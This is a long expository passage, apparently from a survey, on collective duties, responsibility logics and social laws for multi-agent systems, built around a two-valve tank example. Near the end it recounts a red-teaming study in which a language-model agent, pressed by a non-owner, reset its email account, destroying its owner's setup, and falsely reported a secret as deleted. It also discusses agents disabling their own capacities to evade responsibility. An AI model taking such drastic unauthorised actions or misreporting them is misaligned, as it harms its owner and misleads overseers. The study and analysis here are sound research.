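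The tank illustrates half of their result, since the pair has a duty to ensure survival that neither member has. The other half is that an individual's duty doesn't automatically become a duty of the group. Suppose everyone can see that the right valve is clear. A then ought to open it, because that is A's only choice that guarantees survival. But the pair has no duty to see to it that *A* opens the valve, because C could open it instead.

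Tamminga and Hindriks also prove that a group's duty never contradicts the duty of a smaller group within it. But two groups that merely share a member can have contradictory duties. In their example, a person is drowning far from shore. Angela and Bob can save the person by swimming out together. Bob and Charlotte can do so by taking a motorised dinghy, which only Charlotte can operate. Angela and Bob ought to swim, but Bob and Charlotte ought not to, so Bob cannot fulfil both duties. The three together have neither duty.

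If a designer works out a duty separately for each minimal group able to prevent the harm, an agent that belongs to more than one group could receive incompatible orders. To avoid this, the designer has to choose which group will act before working out what each member should do.

### Plans that coordinate the members

Tamminga and Duijf's *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions* (2017) studies groups whose members design and publicly adopt a plan. Tamminga and Hindriks use such plans to define a "member obligation", which is what a member must do to help the group fulfil its duty. Aas's *Distributing Collective Obligation* also uses this term for the obligations of individual members of a group that has an obligation.

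In this account, a plan is a set of joint actions, each optimal for the group, and a member fulfils its member obligation by doing its part in any one of them. The plan "A opens left, C opens right" contains one joint action, and the tank does not burst if both comply. The plan "A and C open different valves" contains two, since either member could open the left valve while the other opens the right. If both open the left valve, each has done its part in a different joint action, so both have complied with the plan, but the tank may still burst.

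Tamminga and Hindriks call a plan "closed" if every combination of the actions it allows individual members is also in the plan. When everyone complies with a closed plan, the group is certain to fulfil its duty. A closed plan can still give a member a choice. If A could open the left valve either by hand or remotely, the plan could allow both, because each works with C opening the right valve. With only the three original actions, the tank has two closed plans, left-right and right-left, and the designer must pick one.

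A closed plan also makes failures easier to trace. If the group has adopted one and does not fulfil its duty, at least one member must have departed from the plan. With "open different valves", the group may fail even though no member departed from the plan. However, a group can succeed even when its members depart from a closed plan, so an intact tank is poor evidence that the agents follow their orders. For example, if the plan is left-right but A opens the right valve and C the left, the tank survives although both agents broke the plan.

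Before the group adopts a plan, A has no reason to prefer either valve. Once the plan is adopted and A knows that C will open the right valve, opening the left one saves the tank in both cases, while A's other choices save it in only one. A's duty to open a valve therefore becomes a duty to open the left valve. This relies on A expecting C to comply. Tamminga and Hindriks assume that, once a plan is adopted, all members know that it is in force, know that the others know, and so on. Each can then act without waiting to see what the others do.

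A plan can also require a member to go against its individual obligation. Suppose again that everyone can see the right valve is clear, and the plan is for C to open it while A does nothing. A's member obligation is to do nothing, but its individual obligation is still to open the right valve. Tamminga and Hindriks allow that either obligation may outweigh the other, so the designer has to decide which takes precedence. At the tank, putting the individual obligation first is safer, because a second opening does no damage and A would save the tank if C failed.

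### Could individual duties be enough?

An individualist might reply that member obligations are still obligations of individuals, so there is no need to give duties to groups. Tamminga and Hindriks respond that members derive these obligations from what the group ought to do. They add that an agent can fulfil its individual obligation without fulfilling its member obligation, and vice versa.

The individualist is right that, once A and C have adopted a plan, A's comparison of its own choices favours the left valve without further reference to the group. However, this depends on A expecting C to open the right valve. If A expected C to open the left one, the same comparison would favour the right, so it cannot explain why the agents should adopt one plan rather than the other. The designer can write good orders without settling this philosophical dispute, because orders addressed to individuals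 are enough if they are derived from the joint choices.

Another approach gives agents a duty to get organised. Virginia Held argued that even a random collection of people, such as passengers who watch an assault on a subway train, can be responsible for failing to decide what to do. Stephanie Collins gives the duty to the individuals instead. As Blomberg and Petersson report in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, she holds that only a group with its own decision procedure can have a duty. Without such a group, each person must do what they reasonably can to show the others that they will work towards the joint outcome if the others will too. They must also do that work if they reasonably believe the others will.

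In the one-step tank, the agents have no time to respond to each other. With two steps, A could open the left valve in the first, and C could see this and open the right valve in the second. The tank would survive even though no one had told either agent which valve to open. But a duty to respond to each other doesn't determine who moves first. A and C may both open the left valve in the first step, or each may wait for the other until the last step and then have to guess.

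Blomberg and Petersson find the same gap in their own example. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, reach a burning building from opposite sides and cannot communicate. One child is trapped in one room and two in another, and the neighbours can rescue the children in a room only if both go there. If Agnetha sees Benny running to the room with two children, she has an ordinary individual duty to follow him, but Benny had no individual duty to run there.

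They also object that Collins's account excuses too much. If Agnetha and Benny each know that the other will refuse to help, offering to cooperate is pointless, so under the account neither has a duty to offer. Collins replies that in practice people can rarely be sure that they won't persuade someone. This reply is fair for neighbours, but it may not apply to two programs whose fixed rules leave no room for persuasion.

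### Asking what "we" ought to do

Blomberg and Petersson think Agnetha and Benny obviously ought to save the two children, yet individual reasoning doesn't give them that answer. Each does best to go where the other goes, but neither knows where that is. Agnetha might assume that Benny is equally likely to choose either room. Going to the room with two children would then save one child on average, while going to the other room would save half a child. But if she also knows that Benny reasons this way, she should expect him to choose the room with two children, which contradicts her assumption of even odds.

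Collins suggests that each person's confidence in the other can rise from 50% until it justifies going to the room with two children. Blomberg and Petersson reply that nobody can rationally infer that a probability is above 50% from an estimate that it is exactly 50%.

Their alternative is team reasoning, in which each member asks "What ought we to do?", finds the best joint action and then does their own part in it. Agnetha and Benny would both go to the room with two children. Blomberg and Petersson report that, for the philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher, people in a case like this have a collective obligation only if each of them also has an obligation to reason in this way. Their own account requires less. A group ought to do something if three conditions hold:

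- doing it brings about the morally best available outcome;
- the members are able to do it together in the circumstances;
- each member has the capacity to see the situation from the group's perspective and recognise this joint action as an option.

The two accounts differ if Agnetha and Benny each know that the other is too weak-willed to follow through. Team reasoning would then be pointless, so neither has a duty to engage in it, and on Schwenkenbecher's account the pair has no obligation. Blomberg and Petersson hold that the pair is still obliged to save the children and would be to blame for letting them die, but that this collective obligation doesn't imply that either neighbour has a duty to contribute. This may be a sensible view about blame, but it gives a designer little guidance, because both agents could stay where they are without breaching any individual duty that follows from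 the group's.

A related dispute is whether an unwilling group is still able to act. Hindriks has argued elsewhere that if Agnetha refuses to help, Benny can't contribute to a joint rescue either, so the pair loses its ability to perform one. Blomberg and Petersson disagree, comparing the pair to a pianist and a flautist who can play a duet even if both refuse to. Strategic logic also leaves willingness out of ability, but a designer who wants to know whether the tank is safe also has to ask whether the agents will comply, which is the question Hindriks raises.

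Team reasoning also doesn't solve the tank problem, because two joint actions there are equally good, whereas in the burning building one is better than all the others. If A and C both ask what they ought to do together, both conclude that they should open different valves, but neither can tell which valve it should open.

A shared tie-breaking rule would fix this, such as one that assigns the left valve to the agent whose name comes first alphabetically. Both agents could then work out the same plan without exchanging messages. The rule should choose only between plans that guarantee survival. If the designer instead built a preference into the values of the outcomes, the pair could lose its duty, just as A lost its duty to open a valve when opening one used a little power.

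### Which statements about groups a computer can check

Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, prove that satisfiability is undecidable in group STIT, the version of STIT that covers groups, if there are three or more agents. This means that no program can take any set of statements about what groups see to and always work out correctly whether some system could make them all true. A designer could have used such a program to detect conflicting rules before anyone built the plant. Their version of the logic has no operators for time, and they note that adding one for the next moment doesn't remove the problem.

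Herzig and Schwarzentruber's proof translates a problem already known to be undecidable into group STIT. With three agents, each joint action is a point in a three-dimensional grid, with one coordinate for each agent's choice. To ask what A and B guarantee together, one keeps their coordinates fixed and varies C's, which means moving along a line in the grid. The undecidable problem is that of deciding formulas about moving along such lines in three or more dimensions.

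For three agents, the translation needs only the full group and the three pairs {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, which are also the minimal able groups in the original tank example. Keeping the team small therefore does not prevent the problem.

Herzig and Schwarzentruber also prove that group STIT has no finite axiomatisation for three or more agents. This means that no finite list of axiom patterns, combined with the two usual rules of inference, can derive all and only the logic's valid formulas. A designer therefore can't rely on such a proof system to derive every consequence of a set of group duties.

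Several restricted versions remain decidable:

| What the formulas can describe | Difficulty of satisfiability | What they leave out at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| What single agents see to, with two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete | What A and C see to as a pair |
| What groups in a chain see to, such as {A}, {A, C} and {A, B, C} | NP-complete | C's own part |
| What groups can bring about in the next step (coalition logic) | PSPACE-complete | What any agent actually does |

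To describe the plan for the one-step tank, a designer needs statements about A, about C and about the pair. None of the three versions in the table covers all of these. Herzig and Schwarzentruber conjectured a general classification under which this combination would be NEXPTIME-complete, the same as for single agents. It would then be decidable, though possibly very slow to decide for long formulas.

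The one-step tank has only 18 combinations of choices by A, C and Nature, so a computer can go through them all, find the optimal joint actions and test whether a proposed plan is closed. Undecidability is therefore mainly a problem for building a universal tool for checking rules, and much less of a problem when working with a finite model of one plant.

### Turning the group's duty into orders

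A has no definite task until the designer chooses which group will act, chooses one closed plan for that group, and writes each member's part as a separate order, for example, "A, open the left valve; C, open the right valve." Both agents must receive their orders. If only A receives its order and C picks a valve at random, the tank still bursts a quarter of the time, the same rate as if neither agent had a plan.

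Both agents must also carry out their orders for the tank to be fully protected. Suppose each agent independently fails to act 10% of the time, and Nature is equally likely to block either valve. Under the orders, the tank bursts 10% of the time. If the working agents pick valves at random instead, it bursts about 30% of the time. The orders prevent every burst caused by poor coordination, but if C fails to act, A opens only one valve, which has an even chance of being blocked.

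## What should an agent do when it cannot guarantee prevention alone?

Even with a shared plan, A cannot guarantee by itself that the one-step tank survives, because C may fail to act. A must still choose an action, and one way to do so is responsibility anticipation, in which an agent checks before acting which of its plans could leave it responsible for a harm, given what the others might do. This uses backward-looking responsibility, but the agent works it out beforehand.

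### Checking a plan before acting

Parker and colleagues call an agent actively responsible for a harm if its actions guaranteed the harm and the harm was avoidable. An agent is passively responsible if the harm happened and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while the others acted as they did. An agent anticipates responsibility under a plan if following the plan could make it responsible, given some starting state it considers possible and some behaviour by the others.

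In the junction example, if both vehicles drive off at the same time, each is passively responsible for the collision because it could have waited. Neither is actively responsible, because the other could have prevented the collision by waiting. A vehicle that never moves anticipates no responsibility for a collision, but it is actively responsible for its own failure to cross.

Avoiding active responsibility is too easy to help much in preventing harm. Parker and colleagues prove that an agent always has a plan under which it knows it won't be actively responsible. At the tank, A can avoid active responsibility by doing nothing, since C might still open the clear valve, but if C reasons the same way, the tank bursts.

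Avoiding passive responsibility is more demanding, and it can lead agents to cooperate even when they cannot communicate. Suppose a tank will burst unless its only valve is opened, and the valve opens only if A and C pull together. Neither can prevent the burst alone. But if C pulls and A doesn't, A is passively responsible for the burst, so A can avoid that risk only by pulling. The same is true of C, so both pull and the tank doesn't burst.

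Parker and colleagues prove this in general. If every agent follows a plan under which it anticipates no passive responsibility for a harm, the harm happens only if it was unavoidable. Suppose the harm happens although some other combination of plans would have prevented it. If the agents switch to those other plans one at a time, at some point a single agent's switch prevents the harm. That agent's original plan could therefore have left it passively responsible, which contradicts the assumption.

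The theorem helps only if every agent has such a plan, and in the two-valve tank neither agent does. If A opens one valve, that valve may be blocked while C does nothing, and A could then have saved the tank by opening the other. If A opens neither valve, it runs the same risk. A anticipates passive responsibility whatever it does, so the check gives it no reason to open a valve. The check can also be slow, because deciding whether a plan carries this risk is NP-complete.

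### Winning, dominant and best-effort strategies

De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, study agents that follow strategies and so can react to events. LTLf is linear temporal logic over finite traces, which describes histories that come to an end. The agent acts in an "environment", meaning everything it doesn't control, and the designer can state assumptions about what the environment may do. For a given goal, a strategy can be:

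- winning, if it achieves the goal whatever the environment does within those assumptions;
- dominant, if it achieves the goal against every environment behaviour against which any of the agent's strategies would achieve it;
- best-effort, if no other strategy does at least as well against every environment behaviour and better against some.

The paper's example is a robot that looks after a plant, which may also get rain. If the goal is to have the plant watered at least once, watering it in the morning is a winning strategy. If the goal is to have it watered exactly once, counting rain, the robot has no winning strategy. The table shows the results of four strategies in each kind of weather. The last strategy is not part of the paper's example.

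| Robot's strategy | No rain | Morning rain only | Evening rain only | Rain both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Water in the morning only | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Water morning and evening | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Water in the evening if the morning was dry | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

Never watering is a best effort, because no other strategy succeeds in all the cases where it does. Watering twice is not a best effort, because it always fails and other strategies sometimes succeed. No strategy is dominant, because a dominant strategy would have to succeed both when there is no rain and when it rains only in the evening, and the robot has to choose before it knows whether it will rain in the evening.

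A best-effort strategy always exists. A winning strategy exists only if the agent can guarantee the goal, and dominant strategies are rare in this setting. When winning strategies exist, they are exactly the dominant strategies, and when dominant strategies exist, they are exactly the best-effort strategies. An agent that follows a best-effort strategy will therefore guarantee the goal whenever it can.

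In their 2025 paper, De Giacomo and colleagues connect these strategies to responsibility. An agent anticipates "weak" passive responsibility, their name for Parker and colleagues' notion, if and only if its strategy is not dominant for preventing the harm. Since dominant strategies are rare, agents often cannot avoid this. The paper therefore introduces "strong" passive responsibility, which also requires that the strategy that would have prevented the harm be at least as good as the agent's own whatever the environment does. An agent anticipates strong passive responsibility if and only if its strategy is not best-effort, so it can always avoid this responsibility by using a best-effort strategy. Not knowing what the environment would do does not excuse an agent with strong passive responsibility.

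The difficulty of checking a given strategy depends on which part of the input grows:

| What the agent checks for | Longer description of the outcome | Longer assumptions about the environment | Larger strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active responsibility | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
| Weak passive responsibility | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
| Strong passive responsibility | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |

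The time needed for a 2EXPTIME-complete problem can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the input. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6. This growth comes from translating formulas into automata, simple machines that read a history step by step and accept or reject it. An earlier version of the paper, *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), notes that finding a winning, dominant or best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete in each case. Looking for a best-effort strategy is therefore in the same complexity class as looking for one that guarantees prevention, and a best-effort strategy can always be found.

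### When doing nothing counts as a best effort

If A is the only agent at the one-step tank, a duty of best effort and the dominance ought both require A to open a valve, though neither requires it to ensure that the tank survives.

The result changes if C can also open a valve. In this framework the agent moves first and the environment may react, so the definition must cover the case where C opens the clear valve only if A does nothing. In that case, doing nothing saves the tank, while opening a valve may not. Opening a valve is therefore no longer at least as good as doing nothing in every case, and doing nothing becomes a best effort. The same holds for C. If both agents leave their valves shut, the tank bursts even though each made its best effort.

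The plant example has the same weakness. The 2024 version counts watering only in the morning as a best effort. Yet the table shows that waiting to see whether the morning is dry does at least as well in all four kinds of weather, and better in one. The morning plan qualifies only because the definition allows the rain to depend on what the robot did.

De Giacomo and colleagues consider a single agent and leave the extension to several agents for later work. A designer who applies their definition to a team can repair it by comparing A's options separately for each way C and Nature might act, as the dominance ought does. Alternatively, the designer can add to A's assumptions that C will not open a valve, and to C's that A will not. Under either repair, both agents must open a valve.

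Even so, A and C can both make their best effort and still fail, because both may open the blocked valve. The duty of best effort gets them to act, but they still need a shared plan.

### Probabilities and shares of responsibility

Some harms are impossible to rule out even if all the agents cooperate. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars approaching a junction in the snow. They crash unless at least one stops. When they brake, car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time and car 2 fails 60% of the time. If both brake, they still crash 12% of the time.

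In such cases, probabilistic versions of ATL can express whether a group can keep the probability of harm below a given level, whatever the others do. Car 1 can hold the risk of a crash to 20% by itself, while car 2 can only hold it to 60%. If a designer could assign only one of them to brake, it should be car 1.

*Responsibility-Aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) introduces PATL+R, a logic that adds causal responsibility to probabilistic ATL. The paper's method searches for joint strategies that achieve a stated outcome, balance each agent's expected responsibility and reward, and form a Nash equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium used earlier for the volunteer's dilemma. It does this with parametric model checking, which treats some of the model's probabilities as unknowns to solve for.

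Mu and Najib's follow-up measures responsibility differently, by giving each agent a share based on how much its strategy raises the probability of harm. Suppose neither car brakes, so a crash is certain. The calculation for car 1 has three steps:

1. Assume that car 2 does its best to avoid a crash. Car 1's failure to brake then raises the risk from 12% to 60%, an increase of 0.48.
2. Assume instead that car 2 doesn't brake. Car 1's failure to brake then raises the risk from 20% to 100%, an increase of 0.8.
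3. Average the two increases, which gives car 1 a share of 0.64.

The same calculation gives car 2 a share of 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, which leaves out the 12% risk that the cars could not have avoided. Car 1 bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop.

In this model, each agent maximises its expected reward minus a penalty, which is its share of responsibility times a weight. Suppose the weight is 3 and each car gains 1 by not braking, after subtracting its expected loss from a crash. Car 1 always brakes, because not braking would give it a share of at least 0.48 and so a penalty of at least 1.44. Once car 1 brakes, car 2's share for driving on is only 0.08, a penalty of 0.24, so it doesn't brake. This is the only equilibrium, and the cars crash 20% of the time. To get car 2 to brake as well and reduce the risk to 12%, the designer would need a weight above 12.5.

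With a weight of 3, therefore, no equilibrium keeps the risk below 15%, although the cars could achieve this if both braked. Penalising responsibility does not guarantee that every agent does its part, or that the team reaches an acceptable level of risk.

Mu and Najib prove that checking formulas of their logic is in PSPACE. They also present a PSPACE result for computing equilibria when the goal is to reach or avoid some state. Their worked equilibrium, in which the cars brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625, is unreliable because the formula behind it gives a crash probability of 0 when neither car brakes, although a crash is then certain.

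### The guard who does nothing

A definition of responsibility that counts only actions, not omissions, can excuse the agent a designer most needs to act. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) separates causal responsibility, which requires an action that contributed to the outcome, from strategic responsibility, which depends on what agents could have chosen.

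In an example from Karimian and colleagues, two killers each put half a lethal dose in a drink, and a waiter serves it. A guard could intervene but doesn't. The waiter is causally responsible for the attempted murder but not passively responsible, because one of the killers would otherwise have served the drink. The guard is passively responsible but not causally responsible, because doing nothing is not a cause in this theory. They also define a combined notion that requires both kinds of responsibility, which applies to the pair of killers but not to the waiter or the guard.

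The combined notion may be sensible for identifying who brought the crime about, but it is a poor basis for preventing one, because a guard who wanted to avoid only combined responsibility could stand and watch. At the tank, A and C could likewise leave their valves shut without either being causally responsible for the burst. A designer should therefore have agents anticipate passive responsibility. Karimian and colleagues suggest that adding obligations might help with bystander cases, for example by holding a daycare worker more responsible than other onlookers for a child in the worker's care.

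### Avoiding responsibility by becoming unable to help

An agent that wants to minimise its responsibility might give up its ability to prevent harm. Suppose A can disconnect its valve controls one step before the tank is in danger. If the tank then bursts, A can truthfully report that it had no way to prevent the burst.

Under Parker and colleagues' definition, A cannot avoid anticipating responsibility by disconnecting if it checks its plans beforehand, because the definition compares whole plans from the start and A could have stayed connected and opened a valve. But if A repeats the check after disconnecting and treats the current state as the start, it finds that none of its plans would make a difference and anticipates no responsibility. The designer should therefore keep the original starting point whenever A checks its plans again. Even then, the check cannot deter A from disconnecting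 if all of A's plans carry some risk of passive responsibility, as they do at the two-valve tank.

Whether a duty of best effort forbids disconnecting depends on what A and the others can do. The 2024 version classifies a situation as winning if the agent can guarantee the goal from there, losing if it can never achieve it, and pending otherwise. A best-effort strategy must get the best of these values available in every situation it may reach. This has three consequences for A:

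- If A could guarantee the tank's survival, disconnecting is not a best effort, because it gives up a winning position.
- If A has no guarantee but is the only agent that might save the tank, disconnecting is not a best effort either, because it turns a pending position into a losing one.
- If A has no guarantee and C might save the tank, disconnecting can be part of a best effort, because the position stays pending.

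The last case is the same loophole that let A do nothing, and the designer can close it the same way, by having A assume that C will not help.

When responsibility is divided into shares, an agent can have a large incentive to become less able to prevent harm. Suppose car 1 has worn tyres, so that it fails to stop 60% of the time, like car 2. If neither car brakes, the worn tyres reduce car 1's share from 0.64 to 0.32. If both brake, the worn tyres raise the risk of a crash from 12% to 36%, but neither car bears any responsibility for the increase because the model treats the tyres as given.

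The definition gives a better answer if the model starts earlier and includes the choice of tyres as car 1's first move. If car 1 chooses the worn tyres, its share is again 0.64 when neither car brakes and 0.24 when both do. The 0.24 is exactly the risk that the worn tyres added.

However, a designer cannot include every earlier choice that affects an agent's abilities. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for the tasks they fulfil, which could cover some of the choices left out. Mu and Najib's formula can include such a reward, and if the reward is large enough, car 1 gains more by keeping good tyres and braking than by being unable to stop.

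## What is left of the guarantee when agents are bound by other rules or break them?

The ability calculations so far include every action physically open to the agents. In practice, a plant's owner or the law forbids some of these actions. If a group can save the tank only by breaking a rule, it may not act. A plan that needs every agent to follow the rules can fail if one agent breaks them.

### Ability by permitted means

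A normative system is a set of rules that forbids some actions agents could otherwise take. We can find out what a group can still ensure under the rules by deleting the forbidden actions from the game and repeating the ability calculation. In *Social laws in alternating time*, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007) do this with ATL, the logic of group strategies. A set of rules, or "social law", is effective if the designer's objective holds once the forbidden actions are removed. An objective is feasible if at least one effective law exists for it.

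A law can also impose a duty to act by forbidding every alternative. Suppose the law forbids B to do anything in the first step except signal truthfully, and forbids A to do anything except wait for the signal and then open the clear valve. This law is effective because the tank can burst only if A or B does something forbidden. If the law merely permitted A to open the valve, it would not be effective, since A could wait in both steps without breaking a rule.

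Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, include the law in the ability formula. The formula ⟨⟨N : G⟩⟩□¬burst means that group G can keep the tank from bursting using only actions that law N permits, provided that everyone outside G also obeys N. Given a complete list of states, a computer can check such a formula in polynomial time, but deciding whether a suitable law exists is NP-complete. These results assume that agents have full information. The agents at the tank do not, so their strategies must also be uniform.

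Rules should depend only on what the agent can observe. If the designer models the rule "A must not open the blocked valve" by deleting that action, A's remaining options reveal which valve is clear, so the calculation wrongly counts A as able to save the tank alone.

### A rule that makes B indispensable

Suppose opening a valve releases scalding steam, so the plant's owner allows A and C to open a valve only after a signal from B. A can observe whether a signal has arrived, so this rule avoids the problem above.

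Without the rule, A and C could save the tank by opening one valve each. Under the rule, they can do so only if B signals, and they cannot make B signal. A and B can still save the tank together, as can B and C, so every group that can save it includes B. If B stays silent, A and C must leave both valves shut, and the tank bursts. If B has no duty to signal, this happens without anyone breaking a rule.

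The designer can repair this by giving B a duty. Its wording determines which groups become able, assuming that everyone obeys:

| Rules in force | Minimal able groups |
|---|---|
| None | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |
| A and C may open a valve only after a signal | {A, B}, {B, C} |
| The same, and B must send some signal | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |
| The same, and B's signal must be true | {A}, {C} |

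A and C can again open one valve each if B has to send a signal, whether true or false. If the signal has to be true, A can save the tank alone, because the rule excludes lies and silence from B. The designer can then order A to open the clear valve, and the law is effective.

However, the repair still depends on B. If B breaks its new duty and stays silent, A and C are still forbidden to open a valve, and the tank bursts. The only difference is that an agent has now broken a rule. To remove the dependence on B, the owner would have to add an exception to the original rule, for example by allowing A to open the left valve and C the right one if no signal has arrived by the second step.

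In *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023) build a duty like B's into the meaning of permission. Their logic covers two agents and includes actions that succeed only if both take part in the same step. If one agent has permission for such an action and attempts it, the other must enable it. Suppose A's valve opened only while B pressed a release button. If A had permission to open the valve, B would have to press the button whenever A tried. But if A never tried, B would not violate A's permission by doing nothing, so A would still need a duty to try.

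### Relying on others to obey

In the last row of the table, A can save the tank on its own only because B obeys. Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, make such assumptions about obedience explicit. They keep the forbidden actions in the game and ask what a group can ensure if it obeys or disobeys certain rules while the other agents obey or disobey theirs.

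In their example, two trains wait at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for one, and they crash if both enter at once. One rule forbids the pair from entering simultaneously. Another forbids train 2 from waiting if train 1 has not yet gone through. If train 2 obeys, train 1 can get through safely by letting it go first. But train 2 isn't guaranteed safe passage even if it obeys, because train 1 might enter at the same time. A rule can therefore protect an agent that relies on it without protecting the agent that follows it.

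### How many agents may break the rules?

Agents may break rules for many reasons. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, mention agents that never receive the rules, agents that gain by ignoring them, and computer viruses. A designer cannot always make obedience worthwhile, and can punish disobedience only if someone detects it. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore ask how much disobedience a set of rules can withstand.

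To model disobedience, they delete only the forbidden actions of the agents that obey. They then define the following:

- A group is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members obey, whatever the other agents do.
- A group is necessary if the objective holds only when all its members obey.
- The resilience of a set of rules is the largest number of agents that can disobey, whichever agents they are, without defeating the objective.

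The main example has four agents sharing one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The rule is that an agent holding everything it needs must release it all on its next turn, and the objective is that every agent keeps getting everything it needs. Agents a and b must both obey, because either could keep the only printer forever. At least one of c and d must also obey, or they could keep both scanners. The resilience is therefore 0. If a leaves, it is enough for any two of the remaining three to obey, so the resilience rises to 1. Removing an agent can make a system more robust if the others depended on its obedience.

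Applying the same calculation to the tank shows how much the guarantee depends on what a disobedient agent might do. In both plans below, B must signal truthfully in the first step, and in the second step A and C must open the valve that the signal shows to be clear. If there is no signal, A opens the left valve and C opens the right under the fallback plan, but they leave the valves shut under the signal-only plan.

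| Agents that obey | Fallback plan, others may only do nothing | Fallback plan, others may do anything | Signal-only plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A and B | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| B and C | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A and C | Safe | May burst | May burst |
| One or none | May burst | May burst | May burst |
| Resilience | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns differ because the fallback plan covers silence from B but not a false signal. B is therefore necessary in the last two columns.

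Any two of the agents can save the tank if the designer writes the rules for that pair, but no single set of rules for this plant can protect the tank whichever one agent disobeys. For A and B to be sufficient without C, A must wait for B's signal and open the valve it shows to be clear. For B and C to be sufficient without A, C must do the same. But A and C then open the same valve whenever B signals, so a false signal makes both fail. To tolerate any one disobedient agent, the designer would have to change the plant, for example by adding a second sensor or allowing more time.

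A robustness condition can also specify which agents must obey, instead of giving only a number. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a system that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. They add a language for such conditions to a temporal logic. In the third column, the condition is "B and at least one of A and C obey", which is more useful to the designer than a resilience of 0 because it identifies B as the agent that most needs protection or checking.

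### What it takes to check robustness

Ågotnes and colleagues prove that checking whether a group is sufficient and checking whether it is necessary are both co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a generally fast way to show that none exists. The difficulty comes from objectives that require something to remain possible. For example, under the signal-only plan, the objective "it is possible to relieve the tank in the first step" holds if A disobeys and may open a valve early, but it fails if A and C both obey.

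Checking whether a group is sufficient is much easier for objectives that must hold in every course of events, such as "the tank never bursts". More obedience only removes courses of events, so it cannot add one in which the tank bursts. A computer therefore only has to test the worst case, in which nobody outside the group obeys, and this takes polynomial time if all the states are listed. To check whether a team of 20 tolerates any two disobedient agents, it can test each of the 190 possible pairs.

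A designer who trusts only some of the agents may want to know whether any rules would make those agents' obedience enough to prevent the harm. In general, this question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy. In the tank example, the answer follows from the list of able groups. If the trusted agents can ensure that the tank survives, the rules can require them to follow a strategy that does so. Otherwise, no rules will make their obedience enough.

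These measures cover only whether safety is guaranteed, so they don't reflect changes in the probability of harm. Suppose B stays silent under the signal-only plan. If A and C obey, the tank is certain to burst. If both disobey and each picks a valve at random, the tank survives three times out of four. The table shows "may burst" in either case, so the designer should also check whether obedience makes a burst more likely once safety is no longer guaranteed.

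### When a protective duty goes too far

An agent with a duty to prevent a harm may also do too much. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make language-model agents fail. The agents had email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines, with no restrictions on which tools they used.

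A researcher asked an agent she did not own to keep a fictional password secret, and it agreed. The agent later revealed that the secret existed, though not the password itself, and she asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting emails. As she kept pressing, it looked for alternatives and offered to reset its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and confirmed when the agent asked her to. The reset deleted the agent's local email setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

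The agent did ask for approval, but from the person who wanted the email deleted, not the owner, who would lose the use of the account. Shapira and colleagues point out that it could have asked her to change the password. They aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often, and this one followed repeated pressure from a researcher. It still illustrates a risk in defining a duty by its outcome. An agent that must ensure nobody can find a password has a reason to delete everything near it, while an agent that must only keep the password to itself does not.

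The tank example has the same problem if A can also shut down the whole plant, which always saves the tank. A can then save the tank alone, since the ability calculation treats the shutdown like any other action. The dominance ought compares an agent's choices by the value of their results. If the only values are 1 for survival and 0 for a burst, a shutdown in the one-step tank dominates opening either valve, so A ought to shut down the plant. Leaving small losses out of the values preserved A's duty to open a valve, but leaving out losses as large as those from a shutdown creates a duty to take drastic action.

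### Wider authority or narrower duties

The designer can forbid the shutdown, but then has to check that the rules together still leave A a permitted action. Suppose A must not wait in the second step, must not open a valve without a signal and must not shut down the plant. If B stays silent, these rules forbid everything A could do. Ågotnes and colleagues exclude rule sets that leave no permitted way to continue from some state. Galimullin and Kuijer instead treat a law that forbids all of an agent's actions in a state as inapplicable to that agent in that state, so the agent may take any action. Under this convention, A may shut down the plant if B stays silent, despite the rule against it. The designer therefore has good reason to search the model for such conflicts before the system starts.

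If an agent cannot fulfil its duty by permitted means, the designer can widen its authority or narrow its duty. For example, the designer might allow A to shut down the plant in the second step if no signal has arrived. A could then save the tank on its own, whether B signalled truthfully or stayed silent. But anyone able to block B's signal could also make A stop the plant.

The designer might narrow A's duty to opening the valve that B's signal shows to be clear. A could then always do its duty by permitted means and would have no reason to shut down the plant. But if B stayed silent, no agent would have a duty to save the tank, so coverage, one of the five conditions, would fail. The designer would have to make another agent responsible for that case or accept the risk.

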